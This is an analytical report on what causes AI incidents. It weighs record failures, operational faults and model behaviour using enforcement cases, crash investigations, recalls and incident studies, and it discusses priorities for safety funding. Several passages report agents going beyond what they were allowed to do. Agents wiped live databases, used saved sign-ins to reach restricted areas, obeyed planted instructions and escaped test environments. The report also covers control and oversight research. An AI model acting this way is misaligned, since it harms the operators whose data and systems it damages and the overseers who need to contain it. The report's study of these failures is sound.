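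Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, is the best-documented example. Between 2017 and 2019 it built four face-recognition datasets from its users' photos and public sources. According to the FTC, the scripts it used to select faces left out blurry images, duplicates and photos from deactivated accounts. For three of the datasets, they also left out people whom the system had identified as under 13. In its settlement, the FTC (2021) required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed from users' photos and to get users' express consent before using their biometric data to develop new models.

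In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management programme for children. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete improperly collected children's data and any models developed from it.

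These cases all concern provenance, but they are weak evidence that missing records cause harm. Everalbum must have known where its photos came from, because its scripts selected them. It lacked permission to use them, which a check before training could have shown.

Records matter more for carrying out the remedy. To delete every model built even partly from a set of photos, a company has to know which models used them, including models adapted from earlier ones. A company without that history might have to delete too much, or might leave an affected model in service. This problem appears only after the violation, so it doesn't show that missing records caused the violation.

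The main enforcement case of this kind from 2026 is the FTC's case against OkCupid. In 2014, OkCupid gave Clarifai, a developer of facial-recognition models, access to nearly three million users' photos. The FTC alleged that OkCupid violated its own privacy policy by doing so and placed no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that OkCupid's founders allegedly had a financial interest in Clarifai, which did not pay for the data.

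A contract would have recorded what Clarifai was allowed to do and might have limited later use of the photos, but it would not have given users the choice that OkCupid had promised them. The sharing also does not look like a mistake that a better record would have caught, because the FTC alleged that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, took steps to conceal it.

The settlement was also milder than Everalbum's. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require anyone to delete a model. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports no financial penalty and no accusation of wrongdoing against Clarifai. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, and told a member of Congress on 16 April that it had deleted any models trained on them, according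 to The Star's *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

### The 2018 Uber crash

Accident investigators usually have a different aim from regulators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes to prevent future accidents and does not decide who is legally liable. It also gets data from the vehicles themselves.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then repeatedly switched its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed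 the system to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The car was still going at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay mattered. If a car travelling at speed $v$ brakes with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$, its speed at the end is

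$$v_{\text{end}}=\sqrt{v^2-2ad}$$

The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 metres per second, so 1.2 seconds before impact it was about 23 metres away. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared (hard braking on a dry road) would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour. This ignores the brakes' short response time, but an impact near that speed would have been much less likely to kill her.

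Several people and components could have prevented the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking off while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

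The incident was clearly an operational failure, but none of its main causes was a missing or wrong operational record. It probably also had a cause inside the model, since nothing suggests that the system was running the wrong version or reading bad data when it misclassified Herzberg. If the model had recognised her as a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had plenty of time to stop. But the discarded movement history and the one-second delay were choices that engineers had made in the software around the model.

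### Robotaxi recalls

In the US, a company that updates a driving system to fix a safety defect has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if no car goes to a garage. The company has to describe the defect in the filing, so the filing can contain more detail about the cause than a news report of a crash.

Occasionally, an incident repeats closely enough to be almost a replay test. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Because both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, a fault in one car's hardware or settings is unlikely. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. The cause was probably model-internal, although the recall does not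 separate learned prediction from hand-written rules.

The distinction can be hard to make, as another Waymo recall shows. In May 2024 an empty robotaxi hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. The software had underestimated the damage from hitting the pole, and the map did not mark a hard edge between the roadway and the pole. The car would probably have avoided the pole if either had been right, and Waymo updated both the software and the map. The incomplete map is an operational failure but not a record failure, because the error was in information about the street, not in a record of which map or model the car was running.

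In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first crash reports left out the dragging. The omission was serious because regulators need accurate reports to decide whether other cars are safe, but it happened after the pedestrian was injured and can't have caused the injuries. A database that classified the case by the penalty would list it as a reporting failure, even though the car's behaviour caused the injuries.

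Waymo filed another recall in December 2025 after its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. Like the other recalls, it concerned how the software behaved on the road, and there was no sign that the cars were running a version Waymo did not know about. Companies have to tell NHTSA which vehicles have a defect, so they have a good reason to track the software versions in their fleets. Robotaxi companies may therefore have fewer record-keeping failures than businesses without that duty.

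### Recalls of medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, publishes a recall database with a field for the cause that the FDA determined. The possible values include "software design" and "software change control". The AI incident databases have no such field. In principle, someone could take the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, look up their recalls and count how many fall under each cause.

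The result would be weaker evidence about models and records than the labels suggest. Suppose a tool for reading scans has missed tumours since its release because its developers trained it on images from one type of scanner. "Software design" would be a natural label, but it would also fit an ordinary bug in the display. If the tool started missing tumours after an update, "change control" might fit better, even if the developers had recorded every detail of the update but not tested it enough. The field also holds only one cause per recall.

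The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of the 242, or 79%, the manufacturer introduced the defect when it changed the software after release. Most of Google's outages also began with a change. But the FDA did not count how many of the 192 involved a missing record of the change, so its analysis does not show how often missing records contributed. Better testing would probably have been the main remedy for many of the 192 defects. The devices also predate modern machine learning.

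The best available count of problems with AI-enabled medical devices records the type of problem but not its cause. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 FDA-authorised devices and links 60 of them to 182 recalls. The most common problem was wrong diagnoses or measurements, which could result from a poor model, a faulty sensor or a mistake in converting units. Separating these causes would require reading each recall notice, and many notices would be too brief to identify the cause.

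### Why enforcement cases overstate record failures

A regulator is more likely to act when a company has broken a rule about records, because the missing document is itself a violation and is often easy to prove. This makes record failures more common among enforcement cases than among incidents in general. If record failures contribute to a share $s$ of all incidents, and regulators are $k$ times as likely to act on those incidents as on others, the share among enforcement cases is

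$$\frac{ks}{ks+1-s}$$

If 20% of AI incidents are record failures, and regulators are twice as likely to act on those as on other incidents, record failures will make up 33% of enforcement cases. The figure rises to 56% if regulators are five times as likely to act on them, and to 71% if they are ten times as likely. Nobody has measured how much more likely regulators are to act on record failures in AI, so we can't work out the share of incidents from the share of enforcement cases.

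Counting charges about records would make the error larger, because a charge or requirement about records often has little to do with the harm:

| Case | What the regulator charged or required about records | Did an operational record failure contribute to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Inadequate written description of risk controls | Probably, but it concerned the code on each server |
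| Two Sigma | Inadequate written policies for its models | Probably |
| Rite Aid | Missing documents about information security | Only under a wider definition that includes alert outcomes |
| Earnest | Must keep an inventory of models and their data | Not shown |
| OkCupid | Must keep records of complaints and compliance | No |
| Cruise | Incomplete crash reports | No |

The middle column lists a record problem in all six cases, but a record failure probably contributed to the harm in only two, one of which involved no AI. Six well-known cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that counting every record problem can give a total three times as high as counting only those that probably contributed to the harm.

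Someone searching orders for the heading "Recordkeeping" would find the FTC's OkCupid case and could easily mistake it for a case about missing records. The charge was deception. The "Recordkeeping" section requires the companies, for ten years, to create records of revenues, privacy complaints and compliance with the order. It contains nothing about models or training data.

The law can also obscure a model's contribution to an incident. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a face-recognition model that misidentifies people can't engage in either. The FTC therefore has to describe what the company failed to do, such as testing the model or training its staff. This is a reasonable way to hold companies responsible, but it means that almost every model error is recorded as an operational failure. The small number of orders that cite model error is therefore not good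 evidence that models are seldom at fault.

The allegations also call for some caution. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings, Earnest and OkCupid did not admit the allegations, and Rite Aid publicly disputed them. A company may settle a charge it could have defeated because a trial would cost more. The detailed figures in these cases mostly come from the companies' own data and are probably accurate, but the claims about what caused the harm have been tested less.

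Enforcement is also slow, which can distort counts by year. The OECD's incident monitor lists *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos* (2026) under 30 March 2026, although OkCupid shared the photos in 2014. A cluster of settlements could look like a rise in incidents, and old cases would make current systems seem to fail in the ways systems did a decade ago.

Crash investigations and recalls are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone alleging a records failure. In the Uber crash and the robotaxi recalls, learned behaviour probably contributed several times, and no failure of operational records stands out. These cases have their own bias, since investigators choose dramatic crashes and a recall requires a defect that the company can describe and fix. They also come from an industry that tracks its software unusually closely. No agency investigates the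 failures of an office chatbot with a copied system prompt and nobody in charge of its settings, and those failures may well have different causes.

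## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Two studies of language-model failures reach almost opposite conclusions about how often the model is at fault. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had caused trouble for the organisation running it. They attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical flaws. Yu and colleagues studied 705 failures among people running models on their own machines and attributed none of them to what a model had learned.

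Both results depend heavily on how the researchers selected and classified incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues included an incident only if much of the conversation was public. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not its settings, so an outdated search index or a wrong prompt would usually look like a flaw in the model. Yu and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they had no category for learned behaviour and so could not record it as a cause.

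Any estimate therefore has to take account of each source's bias:

| Source | What it counts | Likely bias | Does it measure record failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, with MIT's codes | Harm in public reports | Towards misuse and visibly bad output | No |
| Li and colleagues | Generative AI incidents in public reports | Towards misuse; no category for faults in running a system | No |
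| Le Jeune and colleagues | Published chatbot conversations | Towards the model | No |
| Papasian and Underwood | Outages of one Google pipeline | Towards infrastructure | No, only operational failures |
| Chen and colleagues; *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services | Towards operations; no category for learned behaviour | No, only operational failures |
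| Yu and colleagues | Problems with running open models | Towards crashes and set-up faults; no category for learned behaviour | No, only operational failures |
| Paul and Nandy | Failures with a known root cause in systems with several AI components | Towards mismatches between components | No, but the categories are detailed enough to recode |
| Zhong and colleagues | Agents misusing files, including weaknesses that harmed nobody | Towards the harness, which they compare with a better design | No, only operational failures |
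| Wang and colleagues | Harm from an agent's own actions | Towards the agent's decision | No, only some operational failures |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent-related events, mostly without realised harm | Towards weaknesses that security researchers look for | No |
| Companies' postmortems | Failures that a company chose to explain | Towards bad releases and settings | Sometimes, case by case |
| Enforcement orders | Breaches of rules | Towards record failures | Sometimes, but charges about records overstate them |
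| Crash investigations and recalls | Dramatic accidents and fixable defects | Towards how the software behaved on the road | Sometimes, case by case |

None of these sources is a random sample of harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 1,123 incidents from the AI Incident Database, describes them as publicly visible failures, not a complete census.

### Why the sources should not be averaged

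Averaging many biased sources can cancel out their biases when each source measures the same quantity and their errors are independent, but these sources count different things and often lack the same information.

Neither averaging nor pooling the results of three of the studies gives a sensible estimate of the model's share of incidents. The share is 76% for Le Jeune and colleagues, and 0% for both Yu and colleagues and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, but the two zeros come from missing categories. The simple average is 25%, and pooling the incidents gives 6% (52 of 929). The pooled figure would also fall if Yu and colleagues had kept more GitHub issues, even though real AI systems would be no different.

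A larger collection has a similar problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a list of security risks against 6,639 incidents. Only 342 of these (5%) come from AIAAIC, the repository that covers matters such as discrimination and deepfakes. A pooled percentage would therefore mostly describe security problems. According to the analysis, its measurements are also weaker for those 342 incidents.

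Pooling would also count some incidents more than once. The Replit deletion appears in both Kumar and colleagues' collection and Wang and colleagues' collection. Li and colleagues and MIT both drew on the AI Incident Database.

It is better to ask what each source can establish about the kind of failure it covers, and to keep the answers separate.

### Bounds on overlapping causes

Zhong and colleagues found a model cause in 168 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files, and a harness cause in 218. These totals alone limit how often the two occurred together. If one cause appears in $A$ reports out of $N$ and another in $B$, then

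$$\max(0,\,A+B-N)\;\le\;\text{reports with both}\;\le\;\min(A,B)$$

Here the lower limit is 168 + 218 − 290 = 96, and the upper limit is 168. Subtracting each limit from the totals gives the other rows:

| Causes in a report | Fewest possible | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | 96 (33%) | 168 (58%) |
| Model without harness | 0 | 72 (25%) |
| Harness without model | 50 (17%) | 122 (42%) |

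The number of reports with both causes can reach its upper limit only if 72 reports had neither. This could be true, because Zhong and colleagues also found that the user's review contributed to 105 reports.

The arithmetic gives much looser bounds for real harm, because only 158 of the reports are incidents with confirmed harm. The other 132 are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. If all 132 had a model cause, only 36 of the 168 reports with a model cause would be incidents. Between 23% and 100% of the incidents could therefore have a model cause. The same calculation gives at least 86 incidents with a harness cause, or between 54% and 100%.

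Even the 23% depends on what counts as a model cause. Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context and 21 in which the agent obeyed an attacker's planted instructions. Attributing all of these to the harness or the attacker could leave as few as 119 model causes. All 119 could be among the 132 reports without confirmed harm, so the guaranteed minimum for real incidents would fall to zero. The true share is very unlikely to be that low, but these totals don't rule it out.

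Experiments provide better evidence on overlap. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, in 108 versions. For each version, they made a control that was identical except that it left out the hazard blamed in the report. They ran agents based on five current models in both conditions. Depending on the model, the agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

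The hazard accounts for at least (18 − 1)/18, or about 94%, of the harm in these runs, by the formula used for the invented refund case. But the agents avoided the harm in 67% to 82% of runs with the hazard present, so the harm also depended on the model's choices. In most of these cases, either removing the hazard or choosing more carefully would probably have prevented the harm. This suggests that the true overlap among agent incidents is well above the 33% minimum.

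The model's choices matter more in some incidents than in others. In the rebuilt Replit case, the hazard was a set of tests that used the live site's database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. In a case based on the Australian health portals, agents used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. When a hazard causes nearly every current model to fail, it is more clearly the operator's job to remove it. Leaving it in place might not always be an operational failure, though, since saved sign-ins are common.

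The same experiments cast some doubt on how much a record would help an agent. Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool result the agent received. Most of the harm remained when the note gave only the relevant fact, much as a correct operational record would. The harm fell for all five models when the note also named the consequence, for example that running the tests would drop the live database. A human engineer might work out the consequence from the fact alone. If agents often don't, fewer of their incidents will count as record failures, because reading a correct record would not have prevented the harm.

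### Recoding the 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy did not ask whether a record was missing, but their failure modes are specific enough for a rough recoding. A narrow rule counts only the two modes in which one part of a system most clearly changed while another part still relied on its old state. A broad rule also counts modes in which two parts disagreed about the form of the data, whatever the reason:

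| Failure mode | Incidents | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale search index | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed format of a tool's data | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed format of the model's output | 8 | No | Yes |
| Wrong data type | 8 | No | Yes |
| Mismatched text encoding | 7 | No | Yes |
| Total | 47 | 24 (16%) | 47 (31%) |

The model's share of incidents is 8% (12 incidents) if it includes only hallucination from poor documents, and 21% (31 incidents) if it includes all failures that began when the model wrote its answer.

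This recoding is only illustrative because it is based on whole categories rather than individual reports. The narrow rule probably includes some incidents that weren't record failures. For example, a company may know its search index is stale but decide not to pay for a rebuild. The broad rule is looser still. In one of Paul and Nandy's cases, moving a number between two programming languages slightly changed a confidence threshold of 0.85. The number then failed a check for exact equality, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. An agreed data specification might have prevented this, but it wouldn't record which version or settings were in use.

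The figures for model behaviour could be too high, because better documents would have prevented many of the 12 hallucinations, or too low, because a model may have contributed to failures that began elsewhere.

These choices can change whether record failures or model failures appear more common. The broad count of record failures is nearly four times the narrow count of model failures (47 and 12), but the narrow count of record failures is lower than the broad count of model failures (24 and 31).

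The two broad counts also overlap by the 8 incidents with a changed output format, so together they cover 47 + 31 − 8 = 70 incidents (47%). The other 80, such as slow tools and endless retries, fit neither description. More than half of these failures may therefore have had little to do with either records or what the model had learned.

If the 150 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the narrow figure of 16% would be about 11% to 23%. The choice of rule affects the estimate more than this sampling error does, and the sample isn't random. The 97 incidents from open-source projects disproportionately involve two popular software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the other 53 come from a small number of organisations.

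Similar rules give these shares for the other studies of operators and users:

| Study | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6%: updated settings that conflicted with other parts | 24%: also missing settings and operators' errors |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | No suitable category | 21%: model configuration and deployment templates |
| Paul and Nandy | 16% | 31% |
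| Yu and colleagues | 26%: incompatible versions of software | 30%: also number formats that the software did not support |

The broad figure for Chen and colleagues excludes "misconfiguration" (13%), which they mostly attribute to human mistakes. Some of those mistakes probably involved a wrong or unread record, so the broad rule can exclude record failures as well as include other faults.

### Incidents with unknown causes

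Incidents with unknown causes can be left out or assigned to one side, and either choice can change the result. Suppose that an investigator has 20 harmful incidents and can explain only 12 of them. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Cause | Incidents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Record failure only | 6 | $60,000 |
| Model-internal cause only | 3 | $820,000 |
| Both | 1 | $100,000 |
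| Neither | 2 | $20,000 |
| Unknown | 8 | Not measured |

One of the three incidents with only a model-internal cause cost $800,000. These are the shares under different methods:

| Method | Record failure | Model-internal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the unknowns | 58% | 33% |
| Assign all unknowns to records | 75% | 20% |
| Assign all unknowns to the model | 35% | 60% |
| Drop the unknowns and weight by loss | 16% | 92% |
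| The same, if the $800,000 incident was really a record failure | 96% | 12% |

Assigning all the unexplained incidents to record failures, and then all of them to model behaviour, gives the upper and lower limits of the estimate, though neither extreme is realistic. The investigator should report that record failures account for 35% to 75% of these incidents, or 58% if the unexplained incidents resemble the explained ones.

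Kumar and colleagues also left out the records in which the agent's role was debatable. The share with realised harm fell only from 33% to 32%, but assigning those records to one side or the other moves it between 27% and 42%. The small change from leaving them out is therefore little guide to how much they could affect the estimate.

Annotators working from public reports are often unsure of causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy and applied it to an initial 41 incidents. Annotators marked 51% of their labels as "potential" and the other 49% as "known". Using only the known labels would discard about half the labels, but giving potential labels the same weight would overstate what outsiders know.

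A study with few unexplained incidents isn't necessarily more reliable. Paul and Nandy, and Chen and colleagues, accepted only incidents with a root cause analysis. This excluded unexplained incidents, probably including many from the operators with the worst operational records.

### Weighting by severity

Counting incidents gives a lost afternoon the same weight as a death, so it makes sense to estimate each cause's share of total harm as well as its share of incidents. But weighting by severity can make the result depend on a single incident. In the invented example, one incident caused 80% of the measured loss, and changing its label reversed the result. Anyone who weights by severity should therefore report the result with and without the largest incidents, and check the causes of those incidents most carefully.

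The available severity data can't support such a calculation for AI incidents in general. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the ratings in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has 30 ratings, which cover direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. The ratings are ordinal. They rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so two incidents rated 2 do not add up to one rated 4. Researchers could still count the causes of incidents above some rating, but they would need better data on causes first.

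The data on agent incidents have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues count each attack campaign as one record, regardless of how many victims it had, and they found too little information on financial losses to analyse them.

### Separate ranges for three kinds of harm

The evidence supports a rough range for record failures in AI services, only partial limits for harm by agents, and no range for wider social harm:

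| Kind of harm | Record failure | Any operational failure | Model-internal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failures | About 5% to 30% | Probably over 70% | Perhaps 8% to 21% |
| Harm by agents | No range | 29% to 76% as the closest cause | 24% to 71% as the closest cause |
| Wider social harm | No range | No range | No range |

The 5% to 30% range for service failures runs from the lowest narrow figure to the highest broad figure in the four studies, rounded because greater precision would be misleading. It is a range of plausible readings, not a confidence interval. The lower half seems more likely for well-run services, because many candidates in these categories would not count as record failures once someone read the reports.

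The other two figures for service failures come from Paul and Nandy alone. In their data, 119 of the 150 incidents began somewhere other than the model's answer. Twelve of those involved planted text or escalated permissions, so they may have been attacks. Excluding them leaves 107, or 71% of the 150. The figures for the model are weaker because they come from one unusual sample and depend on how strictly one defines a model-internal cause. All the ranges in this row describe failures, many of which harmed nobody.

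The figures for agents come from the 72 incidents with real harm in Wang and colleagues' collection. Counting goal overreach and disregard of instructions as model causes attributes 17 of the 72 (24%) to the model. Unchecked authority, which is close to an operational failure, accounts for 21 (29%). The other 34, including those where the agent chose the wrong target, could fit either category. Assigning all 34 to the model raises its total to 51 (71%), while assigning them all to operations raises that total to 55 (76%).

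These limits apply only to the cause closest to the agent's decision. Each cause probably contributed to a larger share of incidents, because the rebuilt incidents suggest that a hazard and a bad choice usually act together. A reasonable guess is that both an operational failure and the model's behaviour contributed to more than half of the harm caused by agents. This guess is based on experiments with incidents documented in enough detail to rebuild, which may have unusually clear hazards.

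None of the agent studies has a category for record failures, so there is no comparable range for them. It is unclear whether a missing record contributed even to the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face break-in, which are among the best-documented cases.

For wider social harm, which includes discrimination, fraud and false information, the categories themselves are inadequate. Li and colleagues sort harm into 41 types but failures into only 14, none of which covers faults in running a system. Kumar and colleagues' registry can't fill the gap because it excludes deepfakes and most systems that decide eligibility.

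MIT's data gives at most a weak upper limit on the share of incidents caused by record failures. In a version with 1,498 incidents, 567 (38%) involve malicious actors, whom better records would rarely have stopped. A record could have mattered in up to 62% of incidents, but many of those surely had other causes, and the data gives no lower limit above zero. An estimate of 5% would fit this evidence as well as one of 50%, so quoting a figure for social harm would be misleading.

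## What the estimate implies for safety research

A funder could not work out how to divide a research budget from the share of past harm due to missing records, even if that share were known exactly. A grant can reduce only future harm, and only the part that more work could prevent.

### From a share of harm to the value of a grant

The harm that a grant avoids per dollar is

$$\frac{H \times r}{C}$$

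where $H$ is the future harm expected from one cause, $r$ is the fraction of it that the grant would remove, and $C$ is the cost. Existing spending matters because it changes $r$. Researchers tend to take up the most promising ideas first, so the next dollar usually achieves less in a crowded field than in a neglected one.

The numbers in this example are invented. Record failures cause 60 of 100 units of expected harm, and model behaviour causes the other 40. A funder can afford one of three projects, which all cost the same:

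| Project | Harm from this cause | Reduction | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on record-keeping | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Research on model behaviour | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Adoption of known record-keeping practice | 60 | 10% | 6 |

The estimate implies that money spent on model research prevents more harm than the same money spent on records research, even though missing records cause more of the harm. Helping companies adopt existing practices would prevent three times as much harm as a grant for model research.

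With these percentages, research on records would be a better use of funding than research on models only if missing records caused more than 71% of the harm. Adoption is a better use than model research as long as missing records cause more than a third of the harm, so the funder doesn't need to know whether the true share is 50% or 70%.

The reductions matter just as much and are harder to estimate. If adoption cut harm by 3% instead of 10%, it would save 1.8 units, less than model research would. Incident databases and postmortems give some idea of how often things go wrong, but they contain almost nothing on how much a given sum of money would reduce the harm.

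The causes of real incidents also overlap. If model behaviour contributed to 30 of the 60 units of harm from record failures, as well as its own 40, research on models would address 70 units and prevent 3.5 of them. The two kinds of project would then partly prevent the same harm, so funding both would prevent slightly less than the sum of what each would prevent alone.

With the same reductions applied to the ranges estimated for service failures, adoption is worth 0.5 to 3 units and model research about 0.4 to 1. Adoption looks better over most of that range, but this depends on the invented assumption that adoption is twice as effective as model research.

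### How safety researchers divide their work now

The most detailed recent data on this come from counts of conference papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 that were mainly about AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a similar count on the forum LessWrong, covers three of the same conferences and runs into 2026. These are some of the categories in each:

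| Subject | Silva and Oduro: 2,182 papers | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*: 2,328 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses) | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Monitoring | 18 (1%) | 53 (2%) |
| Control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model can do) | 2 | 9 |

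Neither list of safety subjects has a category for version tracking, data provenance or configuration. Safety researchers' evidence is even more one-sided than their choice of subject. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of the safety papers analysed the inside of a model, while 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% used audits.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five leading AI companies and six US universities for terms linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as "hospital", "financial" and "misinformation". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, and a paper about a medical chatbot may still study only the model. A more telling result is that only four papers in their data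 dealt with moderation and filtering, which are part of the harness of most commercial chatbots.

These counts leave out some relevant work that is classified under other headings. Silva and Oduro put research on general reliability in a separate class, and research on documentation under ethics. The ethics class includes 93 papers on documentation and transparency and 190 on copyright, consent and provenance. Together, these two groups contain nearly twice as many papers as there are safety papers on safeguards, monitoring and control, though many of the 190 are probably about copyright law or detecting copied text.

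The estimate also depends on which conferences are counted. Engineers who run AI services often publish in trade magazines or give talks to other engineers, as Murphy and Underwood did, so a count of machine-learning conferences leaves them out. It also omits preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears, and any work that companies don't publish, though a large company may employ many reliability engineers who never write a paper.

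The number of papers is also a poor measure of funding. One interpretability paper might need a student and a small model, while another needs a large team and months of computing. The LessWrong count looked for funders in the acknowledgements and found Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in 120 of the safety papers and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10. But it doesn't give the size of the grants or break them down by subject. None of these counts cover staff either. *The factory-gate fallacy*, a forum post, argues against the common assumption that people who know how to make AI safe should mostly work at the few companies that build leading models. Finding out how many do would require different data.

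These counts are therefore good evidence that published safety research concentrates on models, but weak evidence that society neglects operations. A small number of papers also doesn't show that a subject is promising. Researchers may avoid record-keeping because most of its problems need engineers and managers more than new ideas.

### The case for working outside the model

Operational failures are already doing harm, and competent engineers know how to prevent many of them. An operator can compare live settings with approved ones or keep a test database separate from the real one without any new research. Vardhan recommends other familiar measures, such as checking that data are fresh and complete and setting targets for the quality of the whole system's predictions.

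Researchers in systems safety, the engineering discipline that Leveson helped to found, argue more generally that safety is an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact and no part has it alone. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Boeing told regulators that one of the aircraft's new subsystems had already worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a model that passes every test in one product can do harm in another with different tools and users.

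*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) similarly criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments, for focusing on technical fixes. Dobbe argues that engineers can design safety into systems but never into models alone. The experts acknowledged that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from real use.

This argument shows that better models are not enough, but not that the next dollar spent on models is worth less, because a part can be insufficient for safety and still be the cheapest to improve. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes roughly this reply to a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*. Some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a general rule that excludes either is unhelpful. The 2024 essay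 is less absolute than its title, since it says aligning models is not useless.

Systems safety also supports operations in general much more than it supports record-keeping. Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and they count model-focused documentation practices among them. A company could keep a perfect inventory of its models and still have nobody read it before making a change.

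In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can manage AI much as it managed earlier technologies. They say the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites can still stop the theft. They recommend guarding against accidents with methods from other fields, such as giving a system only the access it needs and adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

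In their most recent essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that additional investment in control is more likely to be effective than additional investment in alignment. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They want funding for research on controlling more capable agents, for turning known methods into usable tools, and for getting companies to use them.

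This is the best version of the case for operations because it addresses where additional money should go. But Kapoor and Narayanan say control is still an unsolved problem, so their argument supports new research as well as adoption. Control also consists mostly of permissions, monitoring and isolation, with better records only a small part.

Those who expect much more capable AI doubt that safety can depend so heavily on control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. A barrier that holds today's agents may not hold an agent that is better than the barrier's designers at finding flaws, and agents have already used previously unknown flaws to escape OpenAI's tests. Such flaws would matter less if the model were not inclined to escape.

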